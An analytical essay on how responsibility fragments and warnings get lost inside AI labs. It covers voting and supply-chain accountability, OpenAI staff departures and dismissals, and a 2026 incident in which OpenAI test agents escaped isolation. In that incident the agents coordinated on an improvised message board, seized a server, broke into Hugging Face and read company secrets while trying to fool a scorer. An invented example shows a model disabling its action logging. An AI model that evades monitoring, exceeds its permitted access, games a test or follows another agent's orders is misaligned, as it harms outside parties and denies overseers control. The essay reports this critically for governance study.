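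Voting on each condition separately can make a lab more likely to approve a good release, but also a bad one. Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If both conditions hold, votes on the conditions lead to release 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct vote on release. If one condition fails, votes on the conditions wrongly release the model 9% of the time, compared with 7% for a direct vote. A lab that cares much more about preventing a bad release than about delaying a good one should vote directly.

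*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a more extreme case from Pettit, in which a company committee votes on three conditions for cutting pay to fund safety measures. Every member rejects at least one condition and so opposes the cut, but each condition wins a majority and the cut goes ahead. Pettit argued that no individual is responsible for such a decision, because everyone opposed it.

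Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, reply that members could have voted strategically. Reviewer B, for example, could have blocked the release by voting that the model's capability was too high. But that would put a false finding in the record, where later reviewers might rely on it. It would be better for B to point out where the votes were leading and ask for a direct vote on release. Having voted no on safeguards is a weak excuse if B saw the problem and said nothing.

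### Who could have prevented it?

Computer scientists have tried to define these gaps precisely. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count someone as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. If nobody meets this test, there is a responsibility gap.

The three reviewers fall into a responsibility gap because any two of them could have outvoted the third. This test is strict, because given how the others actually voted, any one of them could have stopped the release by changing a single vote. Braham and van Hees use a looser test of whether a person had an alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to the outcome. All three reviewers could be responsible under that test.

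The strict test still shows how much responsibility depends on the rules for making a decision. To launch American Minuteman II missiles, the president had to give an order and two officers then had to turn keys at the same time. Any of the three could have prevented a launch, so all three would be responsible if it happened. But none of them could guarantee a launch alone, so if the country needed to retaliate and one officer refused, nobody would be responsible for the failure. Similarly, if a lab requires three signatures to release a model, every signer is responsible for the release. If it requires three signatures to halt a release, no signer can guarantee a halt alone, so nobody is responsible when the release goes ahead.

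*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a real example of the second kind of rule. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, since the governor might have refused. If an innocent prisoner is executed after the board refuses, neither the board nor the governor is responsible under the strict test. This is hard to accept, because the board's refusal was enough to ensure the execution.

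Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows all the earlier moves, a decision procedure leaves no responsibility gaps if and only if every possible course of events includes a point where one person can settle the matter alone. In one of their examples, a dean can either make an unpopular decision or refer it to a committee that votes by paper ballot. No committee member is individually responsible, but the dean is, because the dean could have made the decision alone. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's chief executive could not pass responsibility for a release to the advisory group, because the chief executive makes the final decision.

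Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study the opposite problem, in which several people could each have prevented the same outcome. If the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have made the bill law. Naumov and Tao use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean this overlap in power, not a weakened sense of duty. They prove that when people act one after another, a procedure can avoid such overlaps only if it eventually gives one person the whole choice. OpenAI's rules appear to create an overlap, because the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

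These theorems are about who is answerable for an outcome. They don't show that one person with all the power would decide well. Braham and van Hees reject giving one person all the power. They would rather accept that different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, which makes blame harder to compare but accounts for everyone's contribution.

Naumov and Tao add that when people lack information, someone is responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. By that standard, a lab's executive could escape responsibility because a summary left out a crucial caveat. Thompson (2014) answers this well in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, arguing that some faults are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. An executive should therefore expect summaries to leave out caveats, even without knowing which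 one is missing.

### Following one risk down the supply chain

If a model gave someone usable advice on making a virus more dangerous, it would already have gone through both phases of training, pretraining and post-training, and several groups would have had a chance to intervene.

| Stage | Who could act, and how | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A data supplier could leave out the most dangerous papers | Which models will learn from the data |
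| Pretraining | The training team could filter the data or delay the run | Whether the model will combine harmless facts into dangerous advice |
| Post-training | The team could train the model to refuse | Which requests will get around the refusals |
| Evaluation | Evaluators could report the danger and recommend against release | Whether later changes will make their results out of date |
| Product | Managers could restrict access, and the executive who approves the launch could cancel it | Which caveats the summary of the tests left out |
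| Cloud provider | The company running the computers could suspend the service | What people are asking the model |
| Deployer | A firm that builds a laboratory assistant on the model could screen users or withdraw its product | Weaknesses the lab found but didn't disclose |

Most of these groups could prevent only part of the danger. If the supplier of the papers or the cloud provider refused to take part, the lab could switch to another, and the deployer controls only its own product. But the executive who approves the launch could keep the model off the market altogether. A long supply chain can therefore make it hard to see who had the most power to prevent a harm, even when the answer is fairly simple.

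Knowledge matters as well as power. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the weaknesses. Companies keep some of this information confidential. Some risks also appear only when one company's technology interacts with another's, so there may be nothing to disclose beforehand. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulators should allocate duties according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible. Microsoft, which supplies both AI and cloud computing, funded the project. The proposal would put new duties on suppliers like Microsoft, but it would also suit those suppliers by leaving their customers primarily responsible.

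The supply chain behind an AI model can be very long. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with 36 model providers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organizations. The map includes investors, competitors and regulators, so these organizations don't all share the blame for any one model. It omits private deals. Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organizations build a system together, and that a map can help regulators see where to intervene.

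*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to a harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating the victims, and preventing it in the first place. These may be jobs for different companies. In the virus case, the cloud provider might be able to cut off the service fastest, but only the lab could properly retrain the model. Asking which company should do each of these jobs is more useful than asking which one is "responsible".

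### When AI systems delegate

An AI agent can bring more parties into a task after its user has stopped paying attention, sometimes by recruiting other agents. Reed and colleagues warn that some of these agents may be untrustworthy.

Agents can also hire people for physical tasks through RentAHuman, a website described in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026). Suppose a user asks an agent for something legal, but the agent decides on a criminal plan and pays someone to carry out one innocent-looking step. The worker may not know about the crime, the user never asked for it, and the law does not treat an AI system as capable of criminal intent. Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, and making developers liable for public harm and systemic risks.

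The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control or predict a machine, the less fair it is to blame them for what it does. That is a reasonable defense for the first company whose agent does something nobody imagined. The defense gets weaker with every incident, because developers can foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions, even if they can't foresee exactly how.

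In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try. They drew on 15 papers and 27 expert interviews to list 20 conditions that produce this result, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software project's maintainer online after the project rejected its code. The agent had a made-up human identity, and outsiders could not tell who was running it.

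When Nguyen and colleagues call accountability impossible, they mean only while the current arrangement lasts. If platforms required people to register their agents, for instance, someone would be accountable for them. Cooper and colleagues similarly describe tracing harms through layers of reused models as a technical challenge that people can address.

### Does sharing responsibility reduce it?

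A person's responsibility doesn't necessarily shrink when more people share it. In an example from Jiang and Naumov, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both factories polluted it. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so neither is merely half responsible. The factories' shares of any court-ordered compensation have to add up to the total cost, but their shares of the blame don't have to add up to a fixed total.

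The case is harder when either factory's pollution alone would have killed the fish. Neither factory could have saved them by itself, so both escape the strict test. AI labs use similar reasoning when they argue that a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway. Braham and van Hees's more convincing account counts an action as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each factory's pollution was sufficient by itself, so each caused the deaths, and each could have chosen not to pollute. Similarly, a rival's recklessness does not excuse a lab that releases a dangerous model, although it may mean that the lab's restraint would have achieved little.

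Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to find cases where no individual is responsible. Thompson suggests that investigators should describe what went wrong more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for a whole oil spill, but particular people may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. At an AI lab, an investigator might be unable to determine who caused a catastrophe but could find out who decided not to repeat a test after the model changed.

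A company can also be liable as a whole, so victims can be compensated without identifying the employee at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the concern that punishing a group may be unjust to members who did not cause the harm. Thompson accepts penalties for organizations but objects to relying on them alone, because that treats all members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Blaming only the organization can also hide what needs fixing. The commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to blame individuals, and reported failures such as "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it. Thompson admits that the blame investigators can fairly assign to individuals may still seem small compared with the harm. He therefore wants organizations to name overseers who will be accountable for fixing the structure in future.

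## How do warnings get lost inside an AI lab?

A warning can fail to reach the person who approves a release even when everybody along the way is honest. This is structural secrecy, and in an AI lab it could happen in four steps:

1. Specialists see fragments. An evaluator knows how the model behaved in a test, and a product manager knows how long customers will leave it running. Neither can see the danger alone.
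2. Managers shorten reports for the people above them, who have many other reports to read.
3. Weak signals lose their context. A result that looked odd beside two others becomes a single number.
4. Rules about who may know what cut the remaining links. The evaluator would notice a missing caveat at once but may not have permission to read the final summary.

The first three steps are hard to avoid, since no executive can read every test log. The fourth keeps people from catching mistakes made in the other three.

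### Three summaries of one result

In an invented example, an evaluator runs a new model 200 times to see whether it will switch off the software that records its actions. The model does so in four runs, all on the 50 longest tasks, which take about an hour each. The sandbox crashes on longer tasks.

| Document | What its author writes | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report | The model switched off logging in 4 of 200 runs, all among the 50 longest tasks. We could not test tasks of more than an hour. | Nothing |
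| Team lead's summary | The model switched off logging in 2% of runs, all on longer tasks. | The limit on what the team could test |
| Safety report | The model switched off logging in 2% of runs, down from 3% for the previous model. | The connection with task length |
| Release slide | Interference with monitoring: low and improving. | The numbers |

Nobody has written anything false, but the slide leaves out the long tasks, which matter because the lab plans to sell the model as an agent that works unsupervised for eight hours. On the longest tasks, the model switched off logging in 8% of runs. If every hour carried that risk, the model would have a 49% chance of switching off logging at least once in eight hours. With only 50 runs, the eight-hour figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 82%. The executive looking at the slide has no reason to ask about long tasks. NASA's staff made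 a similar omission when they left temperature off their one-page chart about the booster seals.

Informal conversation can convey some of the warnings that written summaries omit. Suppose a caveat must pass through three summaries, and each writer keeps it 80% of the time. It then reaches the executive 51% of the time. If there is also a 30% chance that the evaluator mentions it to the executive directly, the executive's chance of hearing it rises to 66%. A rule that stops the two from discussing the project lowers that chance back to 51%, even if the rule is meant only to prevent leaks.

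Nobody outside the labs knows how often warnings get lost. Barkett and colleagues argue that it happens because safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and see different information. They cite the public departures of safety researchers who said their employers put products first. These departures are weak evidence of structural secrecy, because a researcher who argued with executives and lost still got the warning to them.

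There is better evidence that labs have the conditions for warnings to get lost. In a 2026 memo quoted by WIRED, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, wrote that the company was training models much more frequently and releasing them sooner. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

Warnings can also get lost in reorganizations, since a new team may inherit the files but not the conversations that explained them. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024. According to TNW, OpenAI disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months. OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and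 chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Jain should therefore be able to connect warnings from different fields, provided each leader recognizes when a partial warning is worth passing on.

### Secrecy with and without intent

Deliberate secrecy requires someone to decide that another person should not know something. It is easy to confuse with structural secrecy because the same rule can produce both.

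Labs have good reasons to restrict information. In September 2024, William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned from OpenAI early that year, alleged before a US Senate subcommittee that the company had gone through long periods when serious security weaknesses would have let hundreds of engineers steal its most advanced models. Limiting access would make such a theft harder. But suppose a lab allows only a few people to read a report on how a model escaped its sandbox, because attackers could learn from it. That restriction may unintentionally keep the report from the engineer who is building the next sandbox.

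Trade secrets create the same difficulty. A new way of building a model can be commercially valuable but make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. If only the project's members know about the method, a monitoring specialist elsewhere in the company can't object until the lab has invested in it, and outside researchers may never be able to object.

Both kinds of secrecy can be present in one decision. An executive might keep a project small because of a real threat of espionage, and also be glad that this excludes its likely critics. A reasonable test is what the executive does after learning that the restriction blocked a warning. Changing the restriction suggests that the warning was lost by accident. If the executive keeps it and finds no other way to pass on such warnings, later losses are hard to call unintended. Outsiders can rarely apply this test, because they would need to know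 about both the restriction and the warning.

Protection from retaliation helps an employee who knows about a danger and is afraid to report it, but it does little for one who has only part of the evidence and doesn't realize that it matters.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was describing the company's priorities, and his statement does not show that leaders lacked information.

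Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, quit that spring after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. What he described is closer to deliberate secrecy, though it concerns what reached the public more than what reached executives. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

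Outsiders might never have heard such accounts, because OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had already left without signing when journalists revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision. OpenAI said it would not take equity from people who refused to sign.

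The agreements applied only to departing employees, so they didn't directly stop anyone from warning a manager. But former employees are one of the few sources outsiders have, and until that May their silence was poor evidence that they had nothing to criticize. thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that the fallout was continuing when current and former lab employees published a letter asking for a way to act if a lab endangered safety. Kokotajlo and Saunders both signed it.

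### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

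The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they followed the company's norms as they stood, and give a separate account for each person:

- Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation, and tried to follow them. In a post quoted by NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as its only reason, without details and without putting anything in writing.
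- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter describes him checking with his managers and removing sensitive details before sharing material. He said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

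They also deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for a September article about how OpenAI built its Astra model. They say they have heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, an accusation OpenAI never put to them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. When the dismissals became public on October 1, it said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. After the letter appeared, it said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said it does not dismiss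 employees for raising concerns. It also praised the three for their willingness to speak up, agreed with their recommendations and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

The reasons for the firings remain in dispute. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did. It may have legal or privacy reasons for that, but outsiders cannot check the accusation without this information. The former employees have given more detail, though they have an interest in how people see their conduct, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant records. METR declined to comment. OpenAI's support for outside assessors counts slightly against the idea that it wanted to end such work, but it can support the work and still have treated these employees unfairly.

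A partial precedent came in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two other researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal. Safety researchers whose work involves outsiders have more chances to break a confidentiality rule, so a run of such cases could reflect retaliation, real violations or unclear rules.

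The October dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues will act on what they believe happened. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak" and can no longer tell what is permitted. The volunteer's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If fear of dismissal raises the expected personal harm from speaking up from a tenth of the benefit to half, the chance that nobody in a group of ten speaks rises from about 8% to 46%. Real employees may be more public-spirited than the players in the game, but fear of dismissal would plausibly still make silence more likely.

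### Do staff feel able to raise concerns?

No published survey allows a fair comparison between labs. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant worries among workers at some leading companies. This is evidence that the workers were worried, but they may still have felt free to speak.

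AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI does not plan to rank the companies, and it tells participants that slanting their answers won't help or hurt their employer. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the results won't show which lab's staff are most afraid.

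Companies' own answers are mostly about their rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether their whistleblowing policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith without being certain. All four recorded answers were yes. In a policy published in January 2026, OpenAI asks staff to escalate safety concerns that colleagues are not addressing "through discussion and collaboration". A policy like this can work only if staff trust it and can tell when a concern has gone unaddressed, which is difficult if they can't see what happened to their report.

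Testimony from individuals is mixed. In February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI announced their departures within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". This broad warning is not evidence that Anthropic had ignored a particular test result.

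The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The letter is good evidence that employees could disagree openly at OpenAI that summer. But signing a general letter with hundreds of colleagues is safer than reporting a specific flaw alone, and the letter came before the October dismissals.

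OpenAI accounts for much of the public testimony, but that doesn't show it is the worst place to raise a concern, since staff at a quieter lab might be more satisfied or more afraid. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblowing.

Most people in AIWI's collection of whistleblower cases from AI and other technology companies raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside only after that failed. But such a collection leaves out people whose managers listened and people who never spoke up. To judge how well a lab handles warnings, an outsider would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how many reached someone who could act, and how many changed a decision. Most of that information stays inside the labs, and an employee whose warning quietly fixed a problem has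 little reason to tell a journalist.

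## Which warnings came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No one at OpenAI had told them to, and it took staff days to notice. Labs usually keep their handling of warnings private, but in August OpenAI published a technical report with a dated record of what its staff had seen beforehand. The report names no individuals and gives few reasons for their decisions, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the events were presented. Even so, it contains enough detail to compare the case with Challenger.

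### From the first note to the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for it, because the test can't measure the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so each was on average about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

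The behavior had begun earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Others soon found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board.

| Date | Warning | Who saw it, and what they did | What others did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw this. OpenAI has not said what the team did next. | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
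| June 27 | A security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network | On-call responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board. They advised that the run did not have to stop. | The same leaders still did not know about the board in early July |
| July 4 to 7 | The server failed under heavy agent traffic | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7. | Their leaders did not realize that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered |
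| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data | OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping ExploitGym that day, and connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 | |

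The break-in came 46 days after the May sighting and 14 days after the June alert. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. It writes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it writes "should have".

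The June decision is the hardest to explain, because responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and using the server to reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board, although at least two groups of colleagues had seen it. This looks like structural secrecy, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid the board from them.

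In July, responders took the server offline on the day they found the intrusion, revoked the agents' access and told the software's developer about the flaw. These steps dealt with the server, but part of the problem was in the model. The model that later led the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. When testing resumed, it went back to the same kind of tasks, and agents were on the internet again within a day. If the leaders had known about the May sighting, they would have had more reason to ask why agents kept doing this.

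OpenAI discovered the attack partly by luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert just after noon UTC on July 19, and OpenAI describes their activity as separate from the chain of events at Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including access keys.

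### What outsiders could check

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

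Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent paused because it had no permission to harm an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it. The exchange resembles Milgram's experiments, but a model could produce the same words as a person for very different reasons. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

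The investigators' findings cover little of what OpenAI's staff knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they spent six days at the company and, at OpenAI's request, concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI had the right to redact their post, though Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

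No outside investigator has therefore publicly confirmed who knew what in May and June. For understanding normalization of deviance, who knew what matters more than anything the agents did. OpenAI has since dismissed METR's main technical contact, for disputed reasons.

### The emails about monitoring

In September, The New York Times reported an earlier warning that does not appear in OpenAI's timeline. According to the article, republished by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security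 measures afterward.

A Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said it had slowed some AI development and needed to improve its safety work faster. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, but this does not establish who answered the emails.

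The employees had found a real gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company already had automated monitors that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it used them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behavior using what it learned from the incident.

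OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that would have stopped the models from hacking, since it wanted to measure how well they could hack. The same reason does not justify leaving out monitors, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not have to lower a model's score. Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, which a team with a release date might prefer to use elsewhere.

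Top executives answered the two employees' emails, unlike the warnings in May and June, although the Times wrote that executives ignored the employees. Production pressure or amoral calculation can explain why the executives didn't act, depending on how dangerous they thought the tests were. Structural secrecy can't explain it, because the warning reached them.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state has yet to prove these claims in court.

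According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of every incident. The company had made some incidents public. In September it disclosed six more under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

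How alarming the figure of 80 is depends on what counts as losing control. Eighty brief escapes that staff caught within minutes would be much less alarming than eighty that nobody noticed. The dates also matter, because OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if many of the incidents happened before July.

OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new disclosure framework. It also argues that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that all the major labs have identified. This argument is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks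 before Hugging Face breach*). But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI had specific warnings and carried on.

The state's lawyers give more than one explanation of why that happened. They accuse OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, but they also write that it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign requires having seen it and may be a calculated choice, while people may miss a sign because they never received the information.

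### Did OpenAI normalize deviance?

OpenAI had a standard before the trouble began. It had restricted agents' internet access and intended them to work separately. Staff saw agents breach that standard in May, June and July. The case therefore appears to meet the first two of the five conditions for normalized deviance, although OpenAI has not published the incident records from the time.

The third condition is that someone with the authority to stop the work officially accepted the breach. The June 27 advice comes closest, but it was given by staff who happened to be on call, and OpenAI has not said who made the final decision or whether anyone formally accepted the risk. At NASA, by contrast, an official signed the 1983 waiver for the booster joints. The decision to restart the tests on July 7 must have been more deliberate, but OpenAI had first fixed the flaws it had found, so the people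 involved probably thought they had solved the problem.

There is no public evidence for the fourth condition, a standard that became looser. Responders tightened access to the server after July 5, which is the opposite of normalizing. They also do not seem to have cited the June decision as a precedent, and their leaders did not know about the message board central to that decision. There is also no public evidence for the fifth condition, a repeated cycle. OpenAI kept returning to the tests after several warnings, but it is not publicly known to have used one acceptance to justify the next.

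A less formal kind of normalization may still have happened. OpenAI describes cheating as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models. People who had often watched models cheat could have seen agents swapping tips on a software server as more of the same, much as NASA had come to treat burned O-rings as routine. The record of the June 27 alert might show whether this happened. If responders wrote that agents had done this before without causing harm, they were reasoning as NASA's reviewers had, but if they wrote that the network controls would hold, they made an ordinary security mistake.

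Diffusion of responsibility is also possible but unproven. The May team might have assumed that security staff were dealing with the internet access, and security staff might have thought the agents' strange behavior was a matter for researchers. OpenAI has not said whether anyone thought this. It acknowledges that the incident did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security problems, which would have made it easier for each group to think another was responsible.

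### Surprise, poor security or a choice?

OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. The lack of precedent is a reasonable excuse for the team that saw one agent using a message board in May, but not for the restart on July 7, when agents had already reached the internet, shared information and taken control of a server. Agents had also used other people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face's platform on May 26, in work that OpenAI says was unrelated to the July attack. The company may not have discovered the May 26 activity until its later investigation.

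Ordinary security failures explain more of what happened. Most of OpenAI's repairs to its research systems, such as stricter isolation and narrower access, are standard precautions at any company with sensitive computers. Independent researchers also told the Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect of a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its competitors than protecting its infrastructure. Weak security can explain how agents escaped, but not why OpenAI continued the tests after staff had seen them escape.

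Hindsight makes the June alert look clearer than it was. Security staff at a large company investigate many alerts that turn out not to matter, and OpenAI has not published how many similar ones it dismissed that spring. However, a small chance of disaster can justify a minor precaution. As an invented example, if an attack on another company would harm OpenAI 100 times as much as pausing one set of tests, a pause that would prevent the attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. The real attack did serious harm to OpenAI, whose largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

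The emails are the best evidence of a deliberate trade-off. They suggest that executives knew about a concern over monitoring and put the release schedule first, but they don't show how likely the executives thought a serious escape was. Pachocki said that OpenAI underestimated its model, which suggests a mistake, but he said so after the attack. If private messages from the time described an escape as likely, that would be strong evidence that the executives took the risk knowingly. The lawsuit could uncover such messages.

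If the Times account is accurate, the lack of monitoring was a choice made under production pressure. The failure to connect the warnings of May, June and July looks more like structural secrecy, made worse by uncertainty about who was responsible for stopping a run.

### Who can stop a run now?

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan. It is writing a list, graded by severity, of behaviors that staff must escalate. The list will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The new rules will also specify which teams must respond, who can pause or end a run, who can isolate a system and who can approve a restart. In the summer, responders had advised on whether to stop a run, but the published account does not make clear who made the decision.

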